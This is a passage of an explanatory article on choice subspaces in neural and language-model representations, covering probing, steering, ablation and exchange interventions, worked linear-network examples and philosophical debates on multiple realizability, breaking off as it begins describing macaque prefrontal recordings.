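# Choice subspaces in neural representations, and whether a functional role implies a specific subspace

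## What a choice subspace is, and what it means for a role to imply one

A choice subspace is a small set of directions in the activity of a brain area, or of one layer of an artificial neural network, that carries the information a decision depends on. Neuroscientists began using such descriptions once they could record from hundreds of neurons at a time. Many neurons in the areas involved in deciding respond to mixtures of stimulus, context and choice, so they are hard to interpret one at a time. Researchers who study language models now use much the same geometry. In both fields, researchers who describe a choice subspace often also claim that the system uses it to make its choices. Whether evidence for that function supports the claim about the subspace is a separate question.

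### States, directions and projections

Suppose an experimenter records two neurons while an animal decides between a left and a right lever. At one moment, the neurons might fire at 31 and 29 spikes per second. The pair (31, 29) is the population's *state* at that moment. It can be treated as a vector, or as a point on a plane with one axis per neuron. With a thousand neurons, the state is a point in a thousand-dimensional space.

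Now suppose both neurons follow the animal's arousal, which takes each whole-number level from 10 to 50 equally often. Before a right choice, neuron 1 fires one spike per second above the arousal level and neuron 2 fires one below it. Before a left choice, this is reversed. A rate of 30 in neuron 1 then doesn't indicate the choice, because it occurs equally often before a right choice (at arousal 29) and a left one (at arousal 31). Only a few rates at the extreme ends of the range identify the choice, and the same is true of neuron 2. But neuron 1's rate minus neuron 2's is +2 before every right choice and −2 before every left one, so the two rates together always identify the choice.

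That difference corresponds to a *direction* in the plane, the vector u = (1, −1)/√2, which has length one. The *projection* of a state r onto u is the number u · r: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up. For (31, 29) this gives about 1.41, and for (29, 31) about −1.41. The perpendicular direction (1, 1)/√2 follows arousal and has nothing to do with the choice. A *subspace* is all the weighted combinations of a few chosen directions, so that one direction gives a line and two give a plane. If u₁, …, uₖ are perpendicular directions of length one, the part of the state that lies in their subspace is

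P r = (u₁ · r) u₁ + … + (uₖ · r) uₖ

and the remainder, r − P r, lies outside it. Most of the experiments in this literature do something with that split. They delete the part inside the subspace, add to it, or exchange it for its value on another trial.

The simplest way to find the direction is to subtract the average state before left choices from the average state before right ones, as *Emergence of cortical network motifs for short-term memory during learning* does for regions of mouse cortex. In the example this gives (31, 29) − (29, 31) = (2, −2), which points along u. *The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026) describes a version based on regression. The analyst models each neuron's rate as a weighted sum of task variables, collects the choice weights from all the neurons into a vector, and scales it to length one. The weights change during a trial, so the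 analyst also has to pick a reference time. *Rules warp feature encoding in decision-making circuits* uses a classifier to find the axes that best separate choices. Subjects in its task could reach the same choice through a colour rule, a shape rule or no rule, so the axes for choice need not also be axes for the rule.

Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, would have missed the choice in the two-neuron example because arousal accounts for more than 99% of the variance there. Any of these methods will return some subspace from almost any data, so Bayones and colleagues use "subspace" for structure that a linear method defines. They reserve "neural manifold" for cases with further evidence, such as the same geometry across sessions and a sign that this geometry constrains the activity.

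A researcher can inspect and change every number in a language model's state, which is not possible with any brain. Most language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers for each token position, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them, and a component called attention brings in information from other positions. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token. The running vector at a position is called its *residual stream*, and here a transformer's state means the residual stream at one layer and one position.

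### Decodability, use and uniqueness

A sentence such as "the model encodes its choice in this subspace" can mean three different things. *Decodability* means one can predict the choice from the projection of the state onto the subspace. *Use* means the system's later processing depends on that projection, so changing it can change the choice. *Uniqueness* means no other subspace would work as well.

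The example could include a third neuron that fires faster before right choices but has no connection to anything that moves the animal. The choice could be decoded from this neuron even though the animal doesn't use it. The example could also include a second pair of neurons that copies the first, with the motor system summing the two pairs' differences. A large enough push along either pair's difference would then flip the choice, so showing that the animal uses one pair does not rule out that it also uses the other.

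Experiments on real networks have found both decodability without use and use with little decodability. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers, which process image patches instead of words, on a counting task. In the final layer, a probe (a simple model trained to predict a variable from states) recovered the count accurately from the positions of the objects, but exchanging the states there no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, exchanging them flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. The middle-layer finding is less secure, since a more flexible probe might have recovered the count. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that a sufficiently flexible probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise, and that even a simple one may rely on a property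 that merely correlates with the one of interest.

Evidence that a model uses a subspace comes from interventions, but different interventions establish different things. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) criticizes researchers for grouping several of them together as evidence for one small causal subspace. Its own experiments concern whether a language model answers correctly. Steering, which adds a fixed direction to the state while the model runs, moved one model's error rate from 0.61 to 0.52 across the range of strengths, while random directions hardly changed it. This suggests that the direction takes part in producing the answer, but not how many dimensions are involved. To investigate that, the paper uses distributed alignment search, which trains a subspace so that swapping the part of the state in that subspace between runs changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. Five dimensions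 or fewer were enough to produce the effect. This result bounds the subspace's size, but another subspace of the same size might also work.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, further distinguish causal relevance from causal role within use. An intervention can show that a component matters and still be consistent with several accounts of what it does.

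Uniqueness is the hardest of the three claims to support. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a successful intervention proves that a sufficient component exists, but not that it is the only one. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) give a reason to doubt uniqueness: if later layers do not respond to some direction, adding it to a steering vector produces a different vector with the same effect.

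Papers often seem to claim more than their methods support. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared wording with method for 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged 47% to 54% of them too strongly worded, depending on how one treats stock phrases such as "the circuit". Language models did most of the annotation, and people checked part of it. A strong sentence counted as strong even if the paper hedged elsewhere. The figure is best taken as a measure of how readers could understand the wording, not as an estimate of how many findings are wrong.

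### Four criteria for a neural representation

In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) set out four criteria researchers use to judge whether a neural response r represents a feature s. In their running example, s is an apple's ripeness and n is its colour, a different feature that might mislead the experimenter. In the formulas, H is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable, and I is mutual information, how much learning one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. A vertical bar means "given".

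- The response is *sensitive* if one can infer the feature from it: I(s; r) / H(s).
- It is *specific* if the feature explains most of the response's variation: I(s; r) / H(r).
- It is *invariant* if, for a fixed value of s, it does not depend on n: 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s).
- It is *functional* if later processes use it as a source of information about the feature. This is a causal matter, and mutual information cannot settle it.

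Sensitivity, specificity and invariance each run from 0 to 1. In the two-neuron example, with left and right choices equally frequent, the pair has a sensitivity of 1 to the choice, and neuron 1 alone has a sensitivity of about 0.05. The pair's specificity is only about 0.16, because most of its variation comes from arousal. Projecting the state onto u raises specificity to 1. Pohl and colleagues allow the criteria to be applied to a reduced version of the response, such as its projection onto a subspace. They add that the reduction has to keep the variation that the brain uses, so a compact summary of the information about s is not enough.

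Decoding alone can establish only sensitivity, and its accuracy gives a lower bound, since a better decoder might do better. Testing specificity requires a model that predicts the response from the feature. To test invariance, the experimenter has to vary the other features. A decoder that still works when contrast or colour changes is helpful evidence, but it shows only that an invariant readout of the response is possible, and the response as a whole may still vary. Functionality requires causal evidence, ideally from an intervention on the response itself, because activity might spill over into an area that plays no part in judging ripeness. Activity in that area would then predict both the ripeness of the apple and the decision to eat it.

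Choices fit this scheme awkwardly. Pohl and colleagues restrict it to features of the environment and leave motor commands and goals for later. For a feature like ripeness, a correlation between the neural response and behaviour is at least a first hint that the response has a function. But when the decoded variable is the behaviour itself, that correlation adds nothing beyond decodability. The four criteria also don't compare one subspace with another, so more than one subspace could meet all of them.

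### Roles and implementations

A *functional role* is what something does in a system: what sets it, what it affects, and how behaviour depends on it. The idea comes from functionalism, the view in the philosophy of mind that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of its causes and effects. In a stock example used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, pain is whatever state results from tissue damage and leads to the belief that one is in pain, the desire to relieve it, and crying out. Similarly, a choice is whatever state results from the evidence and the context and leads to the action. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives a version that suits networks, in which an internal state has its role by being a variable in an abstract causal model of the computation. The *implementation* is the particular physical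 or geometric thing that plays the role in a given system, and a choice subspace is a candidate implementation.

Hilary Putnam argued in 1967 that one functional role can have many physical implementations. Mammals, birds and octopuses all seem to feel pain, though their nervous systems differ a great deal. If many physical kinds can realise pain, then pain cannot be identical to any one of them, which counts against his opponents' view that every kind of mental state is identical to some kind of brain state. Jerry Fodor extended the argument in 1974 to sciences such as psychology and economics. A law connecting one of their kinds to physics would need a long list of physical alternatives, and such a list is unlikely to be a kind in any physical science. The favourite analogy is a computer's copy command, which runs on many sorts of hardware. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive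 Science's *Multiple Realizability*, no single physical process occurs in all of them.

Applied to subspaces, the argument is that if different networks can choose using different subspaces, then knowing the role does not tell us the subspace. This conclusion has limits. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, warns that a role can have several possible implementations without being realisable in every material. It also notes that any coarse description of a system allows some multiple realisability, because it groups different fine-grained states together.

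The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro raised a related worry that two corkscrews that differ only in colour are not two ways of pulling a cork. Similarly, two networks that differ only in how their neurons are numbered have nominally different choice subspaces, but this should not count as multiple realisation. If two implementations differ in ways that matter to the job, Shapiro suspected that they are doing different jobs.

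David Lewis's reply to Putnam bears most directly on subspaces. The statements "there is only one winning lottery number", "the number is 03" and "the number is 61" conflict as they stand, but they can all be true if the lottery has one winning number per week, 03 this week and 61 last week. Pain could likewise be one thing in human nervous systems and another in those of molluscs. By the same reasoning, a role might pick out exactly one subspace in each network, but a different subspace in different networks.

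### Three readings of "the role implies a subspace"

*Between networks*, the statement means that any network that plays the role uses a corresponding subspace. This reading needs a rule for matching states across networks, because a neuron in one has no obvious counterpart in another. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) challenges this reading by showing that even simple linear networks can compute the same function with different internal representations. Networks may still share something more abstract than a subspace. Hu and colleagues cite studies of circuits, the sets of interacting components behind a behaviour, in which the algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model size while the components that carried it out changed.

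*Within one layer*, it means that only one subspace plays the role in this network, at this layer and under these conditions. Lewis's reply does not affect this reading. Terence Horgan went further than Putnam and suggested in 1993 that mental states might have many possible realisations even in one person's brain at one moment. If he was right, that would count against this reading. For language models, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. But a circuit runs through many layers, so the proof does not directly apply to subspaces within a single layer.

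Read *across contexts and time*, the claim is that the same subspace plays the role whenever this network makes this sort of choice, whether early or late in a trial, under different instructions, or after more learning. An analyst who fixes a choice axis at one time and uses it throughout assumes this. Philosophers who doubt the corresponding claim about minds cite plasticity, since other neural structures can take over a function after injury or during development. Their critics reply that the recovered function is usually worse than the original and may not be the same function.

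That dispute depends partly on how finely one describes the role. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected in 1999 that people who argue for multiple realisability tend to describe psychological states coarsely and brains finely, which makes a mismatch almost certain. "Determines whether the output is left or right" is a coarse role, and many subspaces may fit it. Fewer will fit a role that also specifies which inputs set the variable, when they set it, and which other outputs the variable does not affect.

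## How far a function fixes the subspace behind it: theory and a small worked network

In a network with only a few units (artificial neurons), we can write down every weight and check these readings by arithmetic. Changing the weights is enough to test the reading between networks. To test the reading within one layer, an experimenter needs to keep the weights fixed while probing, steering, removing and exchanging parts of the network's state.

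### One function, many sets of weights

A *two-layer linear network* multiplies a list of inputs x by a matrix of weights W₁, which gives the state h = W₁x. It then multiplies the state by a second matrix W₂, the *readout*, which gives the output y = W₂h. Now take any invertible matrix Q, meaning one whose effect another matrix, Q⁻¹, undoes exactly. Replacing W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹ gives

y = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

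The output is the same as before for every input, although every state has changed from h to Qh.

Suppose x₁ is the evidence for the right lever and x₂ is the evidence for the left. The network computes y = x₁ − x₂ and chooses the right lever if y is positive. The simplest version copies the inputs into the state, so W₁ is the identity matrix and the readout is (1, −1). Rotating the states by 90 degrees gives a second version, and applying a shear, which slides them sideways, gives a third.

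| Network | State h | Readout W₂ | States for inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (x₁, x₂) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1.41 |
| Rotated | (−x₂, x₁) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) and (−1, 0) | 1.41 |
| Sheared | (x₁ + x₂, x₂) | (1, −2) | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 1 |

The original and rotated networks give the same answer to every input, although their readout directions are perpendicular. If a choice subspace had to have the same coordinates in every network, this would refute the claim that a functional role implies a specific subspace across networks. But the axes of the two state spaces are unrelated, so a fair comparison requires first looking for a way to match the states. Here, a quarter turn maps each state of the original network to the rotated network's state for the same input, preserving all distances and angles.

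No rotation can match the sheared network to the original, because the shear changes the distances between states. The states for (1, 0) and (0, 1) are closer together than before, while those for (0, 0) and (0, 1) have moved from 1 apart to 1.41 apart. The shear also separates two possible meanings of "the choice direction", the readout and the change in state that raises the output. In the original network, adding (0.5, −0.5) to the state raises the output by 1, and this vector lies along the readout. In the sheared network, the corresponding vector is Q(0.5, −0.5) = (0, −0.5). Adding it also raises the output by 1, but it lies along the second unit alone, at an angle to the readout (1, −2).

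Venkatesh and Kurapath prove a version of this for networks with nonlinear later layers. If an invertible matrix A transforms the states of one layer, and the next layer's weights absorb A⁻¹, then adding Av in the new network has exactly the same effect as adding v in the old one. They point out that this freedom does not apply to a finished model, because it requires changing the weights. The result limits what we can infer about one network's subspace from another's.

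Whether the sheared network counts as using "the same" subspace depends on which transformations one ignores. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists six groups of transformations that researchers ignore, from renumbering the units to arbitrary affine maps. It also describes a disagreement over invertible linear maps. Some researchers want to ignore these maps because a following linear layer could always undo them. Others prefer to ignore only orthogonal transformations, which are rotations and reflections. They object that if all invertible linear maps are ignored and a layer has more units than there are test inputs, any two sets of linearly independent states count as equivalent. They add that training is sensitive to such maps. The claim between networks holds for all three networks above if one ignores every invertible linear map, but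 this makes it a weak claim. The stronger version, which ignores only orthogonal transformations, fails for the sheared network.

### Same information, same function, same geometry

Two papers appear to disagree about whether similar representations guarantee similar function. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove that they do, though the converse does not hold. *Not all solutions are created equal* concludes that neither kind of similarity guarantees the other.

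The difference lies in the definitions. Almudévar and Ortega call two representations functionally similar for a task if neither contains information about the answer that the other lacks, and representationally similar if neither contains information about the input that the other lacks. Since the input determines the right answer, representational similarity implies functional similarity. Both definitions concern the information an ideal reader could extract. *Not all solutions are created equal* instead compares the outputs that networks produce, which also depend on the readout. For example, a network with the same states as the original but the readout (1, 1) would compute x₁ + x₂, which is a different function.

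By Almudévar and Ortega's definition, the original, rotated and sheared networks all have the same representation, because one can recover both inputs from any of them. A fourth network with state (x₁ − x₂, 0) and readout (1, 0) has a different representation because it has lost the sum x₁ + x₂, although it still contains everything the choice requires. Almudévar and Ortega also define similarity relative to the maps a reader can apply. The original and sheared states are interchangeable for a reader that can apply any linear map, but not for one limited to rotations.

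### Which solutions fix the geometry

No invertible Q could have turned the original network into the fourth, because an invertible matrix discards nothing. *Not all solutions are created equal* therefore describes all the weights that give a two-layer linear network the lowest possible training error. It identifies four classes of these solutions, some of which lie inside others. In the table, X is the matrix of training inputs, and ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix M.

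| Class | What the weights minimise, besides training error | Freedom left in the states on the training inputs |
|---|---|---|
| General linear solutions | nothing further | almost complete |
| Least-squares solutions | ‖W₂W₁‖², the size of the overall function | almost complete |
| Minimum representation-norm solutions | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², the size of the states and the readout | rotation and reflection |
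| Minimum weight-norm solutions | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖², the size of all weights | rotation and reflection |

The paper illustrates "almost complete" with a task that links items to their places in a hierarchy. It gives weights that solve the task perfectly while the items' states, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant. But in both minimum-norm classes, the training data determine how similar any two states are. With the smallest states and readout, items that are close in the hierarchy have similar states. With the smallest weights, the similarities reflect both the hierarchy and the statistics of the inputs.

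The lever example has a simple minimum-norm solution. Suppose the network trains on two inputs, (1, 0) with target 1 and (0, 1) with target −1. Both minimum-norm classes then consist of the same networks:

h = 0.84 (x₁ − x₂) R, with readout 1.19 R

where R is any vector of length one. Every state lies on a single line and the network discards x₁ + x₂. The geometry is fixed, with the two training states on opposite sides of zero at a distance of 0.84. The direction R is not. So each of these networks has exactly one line that carries the choice, and the line can point anywhere, much like Lewis's lottery with its one winning number per week.

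The paper considers three pressures that might lead a network to a minimum-norm class. Input noise does not favour such a class. If noise ξ is added to x, the output is off by W₂W₁ξ, which depends only on the product of the two matrices. Robustness to input noise therefore favours a small overall function, and hence the least-squares class, but it does not constrain Q, which leaves the product unchanged. Low error on new data does not favour a minimum-norm class either, because it also depends only on the product. It can constrain what the network does with input directions that were absent from training, but not how the function is divided between the two layers.

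The effect of weight noise does depend on that division. An error in a first-layer weight reaches the output multiplied by a readout weight, and an error in a readout weight reaches it multiplied by a unit's activity, so large readouts and large states both make the network fragile. The paper scales the noise to suit the sizes of the two layers, which makes the expected extra loss proportional to ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² plus a constant. For the lever task with its two training inputs, this sum is 4 for the original and rotated networks, 8 for the sheared one and 2.83 at the minimum. Rotation leaves the sum unchanged and the shear doubles it, so robustness to weight noise fixes the geometry up to rotation and reflection.

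The full classification covers only two-layer linear networks, but the paper reports similar freedom in a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units, trained to recognise handwritten digits. Altering the weights made the states for 1,024 training images together form a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted label of any training image. The exact outputs did change. Other alterations preserved the outputs exactly, such as duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies, or adding units that don't feed into any later unit. These output-preserving changes made the network more sensitive to noise in its weights but not to noise in its inputs, as in the linear case.

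These results affect how one compares subspaces between networks and over time. In the paper, how well linear regression predicted one linear network's states from another's depended mainly on the two networks' classes, and less on whether they computed the same function. In another test, a network's weights changed at random while its outputs stayed the same, and a linear decoder fitted to the initial states soon became inaccurate. So if a choice axis stops working after a week, the animal or network has not necessarily changed how it chooses.

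This does not establish that trained networks vary so much. The paper does not analyse learning, and it notes that common training methods seem to favour solutions with small weights. If so, networks trained on the same task may well share their geometry, but this would be a result of how they were trained, and one could not predict the geometry from the function alone.

### Four tests on a network with four units

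The reading within one layer holds the weights fixed. Consider a network with four hidden units and the state

h = (c, c, 0, s)

where c is +1 before a right choice and −1 before a left one. The fourth entry, s, is also +1 or −1, equally often and regardless of the choice. The output is

y = h₁ + 2h₃

and its sign is the action. In ordinary runs h₃ is 0, so y equals c. The network extends a three-unit example by Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. In that example the state is (x, 0, x) for an input x, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃.

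Unit 1 is the mediator, the part of the state through which the choice reaches the output. Unit 2 holds a copy of the choice but does not affect the output. Unit 3 is dormant. It would affect the output if it varied, but it never does. Unit 4 varies but is unrelated to the action. The readout vector is w = (1, 0, 2, 0).

A linear *probe* with weights p predicts c perfectly if p · h = c for every state that occurs. This requires p₁ + p₂ = 1 and p₄ = 0, but p₃ can be anything because unit 3 is always 0, so there are infinitely many perfect probes. Training usually penalises large weights, and the perfect probe with the smallest weights is (½, ½, 0, 0), which puts half its weight on the copy that the network ignores. Subtracting the average state before left choices from the average before right ones gives the same direction, (1, 1, 0, 0). The readout (1, 0, 2, 0) is also a perfect probe, but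 no amount of data from ordinary runs would distinguish it from the others.

*Steering* by a vector v changes the output by w · v = v₁ + 2v₃. Adding any amount to unit 2 has no effect. Adding −1 to unit 3 changes an output of +1 to −1, which turns a right choice into a left one. Unit 1 needs −2 for the same result. An experimenter who ranked units by how strongly steering them changes the output would put unit 3 first, although it is dormant and plays no part in any ordinary choice.

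*Removal* deletes the part of the state that lies in a given subspace. Setting unit 1 to zero leaves (0, c, 0, s), so the output is 0 and the network has no basis for choosing. Removing the probe direction deletes c from both units 1 and 2, so the output is again 0. A new probe could still read the choice from unit 2 after unit 1 is removed, but not after the probe direction is removed. Removing unit 2, 3 or 4 does not change the output.

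For an *exchange*, let h_B be the state in the run that the experimenter alters and h_A the state in the run that supplies the new value. Exchanging along a direction d of length one gives

h_new = h_B + (d · h_A − d · h_B) d

A left run has c = −1 and a right run has c = +1. A *whole-state exchange* replaces all four entries of the left run's state with those from the right run, which moves the output from −1 to +1, a change of 2. Exchanging unit 1 alone gives (1, −1, 0, s) and also changes the output by 2. Exchanging along the probe direction gives (1, 1, 0, s) and produces the same change.

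The direction (0, 1, 1, 0)/√2 excludes unit 1 and combines unit 2, the unused copy, with unit 3, the dormant unit. Exchanging along it gives (−1, 0, 1, s), so the output is −1 + 2 = +1, again a change of 2. The two runs differ in unit 2, and the exchange moves units 2 and 3 together, so that difference also changes unit 3, which affects the output. Exchanging either unit by itself does not change the output.

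The next table gives results for several directions, all scaled to length one. The steering column shows the change in output when one adds the direction itself, and the removal column starts from an output of +1.

| Direction | Does the projection reveal the choice? | Steering | Output after removal | Change on exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1, the mediator | yes | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Unit 2, the unused copy | yes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
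| Unit 3, dormant | no | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Unit 4, irrelevant | no | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2, the probe | yes | 0.71 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0)/√2, copy and dormant unit | yes | 1.41 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 0, 2, 0)/√5, the readout | yes | 2.24 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 8, 4, 0)/9 | yes | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (0.71, 0.44, 0.55, 0) | yes | 1.81 | −1.08 | 4.16 |

### Why a successful exchange does not single out a direction

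For a direction d without a unit-4 part, the change in output when one exchanges from a right run into a left one is

e(d) = 2 (d₁ + d₂)(d₁ + 2d₃)

The first bracket, with the 2, is the difference between the two runs along d. The second is the output's response to a change along d. Any direction that includes unit 4 makes the effect depend on the values of s in the two runs, so we can exclude such directions.

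The largest value of e(d) is 1 + √10, or about 4.16, and the last row of the table shows the direction that reaches it. A single direction can move the output more than twice as far as the whole state does because the rest of the state would move it by −2.16, and the two parts add up to the whole state's effect of 2. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that such sums hold in general, to a first approximation. Removing this direction reverses the choice, from +1 to −1.08.

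One might hope to avoid such directions by insisting on an effect of exactly 2, the same as that of the whole state. But infinitely many directions meet this condition. For every number t except −½, the direction

((1 − t)²/(1 + 2t), 1, t, 0)

gives exactly 2 once scaled to length one. Setting t = 0 gives the probe direction and t = 1 gives (0, 1, 1, 0). As t approaches −½ the direction approaches unit 1, and as t grows without limit it approaches the readout.

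Combining the tests rules out some directions but does not identify a single one. The direction (1, 8, 4, 0)/9, which belongs to this family with t = ½, has the same entries as unit 1 in every column of the table, even though unit 1 accounts for only about 1% of its squared length. All four tests depend only on how much the state varies along d between the two choices and how strongly the output responds to d, so they cannot distinguish two directions that agree on both. Only one other direction matches unit 1 on both quantities in this network, but infinitely many would if the network had another unit with constant activity and no outgoing connections.

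One response is to reject any exchange that produces a state the network never enters. This excludes (0, 1, 1, 0), because an exchange there gives unit 3 a value of 1. It also excludes unit 1, because an exchange there makes units 1 and 2 disagree, and in ordinary runs they always agree. Only the probe direction remains, so the requirement does give a unique answer, but it isn't the mediator.

Another response is to remove the part of a direction that has no downstream effect. Without unit 2, the probe direction becomes unit 1 and still works, while (0, 1, 1, 0) becomes unit 3 and stops working. A further option is to enlarge the subspace. Exchanging the full plane of units 2 and 3, instead of one line in it, has no effect because unit 3 then takes its ordinary value of 0. Both checks appear to show that (0, 1, 1, 0) is a fake.

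They do so only if the four units are the right parts to divide the state into. Makelov and colleagues raise this problem for their own three-unit network, and the same holds here. Describe the state by its projections g₁, g₂ and g₃ onto three new perpendicular axes, (0, 1, 1, 0)/√2, (2, 1, −1, 0)/√6 and (1, −1, 1, 0)/√3, and leave unit 4 as it is. In ordinary runs these projections are 0.71c, 1.22c and 0, and the output is

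y = 1.41 g₁ + 1.73 g₃

The network looks the same as before, with g₁ carrying the choice to the output, g₂ as an unused copy and g₃ dormant. But g₁ is the supposed fake, and unit 1 is now a mixture of the unused copy and the dormant axis, so both checks would reject it.

Such axes exist for every direction that gives exactly 2. Let Δ = (2, 2, 0, 0) be the difference between the two runs' states. Subtracting the parts of Δ and the readout w that lie along d leaves two remainders. Their dot product is w · Δ − (d · Δ)(w · d), the whole-state effect minus the effect of d. When the two effects are equal, the remainders are perpendicular. The remainder of Δ then varies with the choice without affecting the output, while the remainder of w affects the output but does not vary with the choice. (When d is the probe direction or the readout direction, one of the remainders is zero.) In this linear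 network, then, if d passes the exchange test exactly, there is some set of axes in which d is the mediator.

Calling unit 1 the real mediator requires a reason to prefer the original axes. Makelov and colleagues offer one for language models, where a change of axes that made a suspect direction count as a real mediator would have to mix the activity of different components, such as attention heads and the layers between them. Other research suggests that these components do different jobs. That seems a good reason where the components are distinct, though it depends on knowledge of the architecture that exchanges do not provide. The argument is weaker inside a residual stream, where a feature need not line up with the individual entries of the vector. Researchers disagree about whether particular published subspaces are artefacts of this kind.

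### What the null space leaves open

The weights determine a unique readout vector. In the four-unit network the output is h₁ + 2h₃, and any other readout vector would give a different output for some state. But many vectors can produce the same effect on the output. Adding a vector v to the state lowers the output by 2 exactly when v₁ + 2v₃ = −2. The perpendicular vectors (−2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −1, 0) both satisfy this condition. The vectors (−2, 10, 0, 0) and (−2, −10, 0, 0) also satisfy it, though they point in nearly opposite directions.

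Any two of these vectors differ by a member of the readout's *null space*, the set of changes that don't affect the output. For a weight matrix W, it contains every v with Wv = 0. In the four-unit network it has three dimensions, spanned by unit 2, unit 4 and (2, 0, −1, 0). In the last vector, the rise in unit 1 and the fall in unit 3 cancel out. Adding any vector from the null space to a steering vector doesn't change its effect on the output.

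Probes have a matching freedom, since adding any direction along which ordinary states do not vary, such as unit 3 or (1, −1, 0, 0), leaves their predictions unchanged. The two kinds of freedom are easy to confuse because both involve directions that "don't matter". Unit 3 does not matter to a probe but matters a great deal to steering, while unit 2 matters a great deal to a probe but not to steering.

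Venkatesh and Kurapath extend the argument to language models. The layers after the steered one are nonlinear, but a matrix J approximates them for small changes to the state. Each entry of J is the rate at which one token's score changes with one entry of the state. Steering by αv, where α is the strength, then changes the scores by about αJv. If Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect in this approximation. When the state has d entries, such vectors v₀ form a space of d − rank(J) dimensions.

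How much this proves depends on which outputs one cares about. A language model has some 50,000 possible next tokens and a state with a few thousand entries, so J has far more rows than columns and could have no null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that in practice the outputs respond only weakly to most directions. They support this by reporting that the states of one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, varied appreciably along only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions.

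This figure is weak support because it describes where states vary, not what the output responds to, and unit 3 shows how much the two can differ. The paper states that it has not verified that they coincide. It also used only 200 prompts, and if each contributed one state, as the set-up suggests, the method could not have found more than 199 dimensions. Its experiments, in which altered steering vectors worked about as well as the originals, are more direct evidence.

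The argument is much stronger for a choice between two options, because the relevant output is then a single number, such as the score of "left" minus the score of "right". This number responds to small changes in the state along only one direction, so the null space has all the remaining dimensions, 4,095 of them in a state with 4,096 entries. But J depends on the state, so a vector in the null space for one prompt may have an effect on another, and a steering vector has to work on many prompts. The more varied the prompts, the fewer pairs of vectors will have the same effect on all of them.

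Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) build this requirement into a definition in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. A change v belongs to the *behavioural null space*, relative to a set of states, if adding v leaves the output unchanged for every state in the set. Despite its name, the behavioural null space need not be a subspace. If the four-unit network outputs the action rather than the number y, adding 0.5 to unit 1 never changes the output, but adding 1.5 turns every left choice into a right one.

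Grant and colleagues also note that a change with no effect on the final output may still alter the intermediate layers. Such a change would not affect a claim about the network's behaviour, but it could undermine a claim about how the network produces that behaviour.

### Narrower roles and better-aligned networks

Adding outputs shrinks the null space, so in this sense a more detailed role is compatible with fewer subspaces. Suppose the four-unit network had a second output that reads unit 2 and reports the network's choice. A whole-state exchange from a right run to a left one would then change both the action and the report. One could also look for a direction that changes the action output by exactly 2 without changing the report.

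This rules out (0, 1, 1, 0), which moves the report by 1, and the probe direction, which moves it by 2. Of the infinitely many directions that passed before, only unit 1 and (1, 0, 2, 0) remain, so the more detailed role narrows down the mediator but does not uniquely identify it.

The four-unit network is also an awkward case by design. Its states vary with the choice along (1, 1, 0, 0), while its output reads (1, 0, 2, 0), and these directions are 72 degrees apart. In a network from one of the minimum-norm classes, they would coincide. If the only task is to turn c into an action, the state is some multiple of cR and the readout some multiple of R. The effect of exchanging along d is then

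e(d) = 2 (d · R)²

which reaches 2 only when d lies along R itself and can never exceed it. The smallest perfect probe lies along R too, as does the shortest steering vector with a given effect. Steering vectors still have their null-space freedom, since anything perpendicular to R can be added, but an exchange now has a single right answer. The pressure that fixes the geometry between networks, robustness to noise in the weights, would thus also let an exchange identify the subspace within each one.

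That conclusion holds for a network with one task and no redundant parts. A layer of a language model serves many tasks, so its states vary along many directions that do not affect a given choice, and later layers read many directions that do not change with that choice. Small overall weights therefore do not guarantee that variation and readout align for any particular choice.

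## Recordings of brain activity during choices

Experimenters cannot read off the weights in an animal's brain. If they only record, they observe some of the neurons, the stimulus and the behaviour. This is like fitting probes to the four-unit network without being able to steer it or to remove or exchange anything. They can still find out which variables are decodable, how the directions of those variables lie relative to one another, and when each variable appears.

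### A choice axis in prefrontal cortex

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, trained two macaques to judge a patch of moving red and green dots in two ways. Depending on a cue, the monkey had to report either the main direction of motion or the main colour by making a saccade (a quick eye movement) to one of two targets. The same dots could therefore require opposite answers under the two cues. Motion strongly affected the monkeys' choices when it was relevant and only weakly when it wasn't, and the same held for colour.

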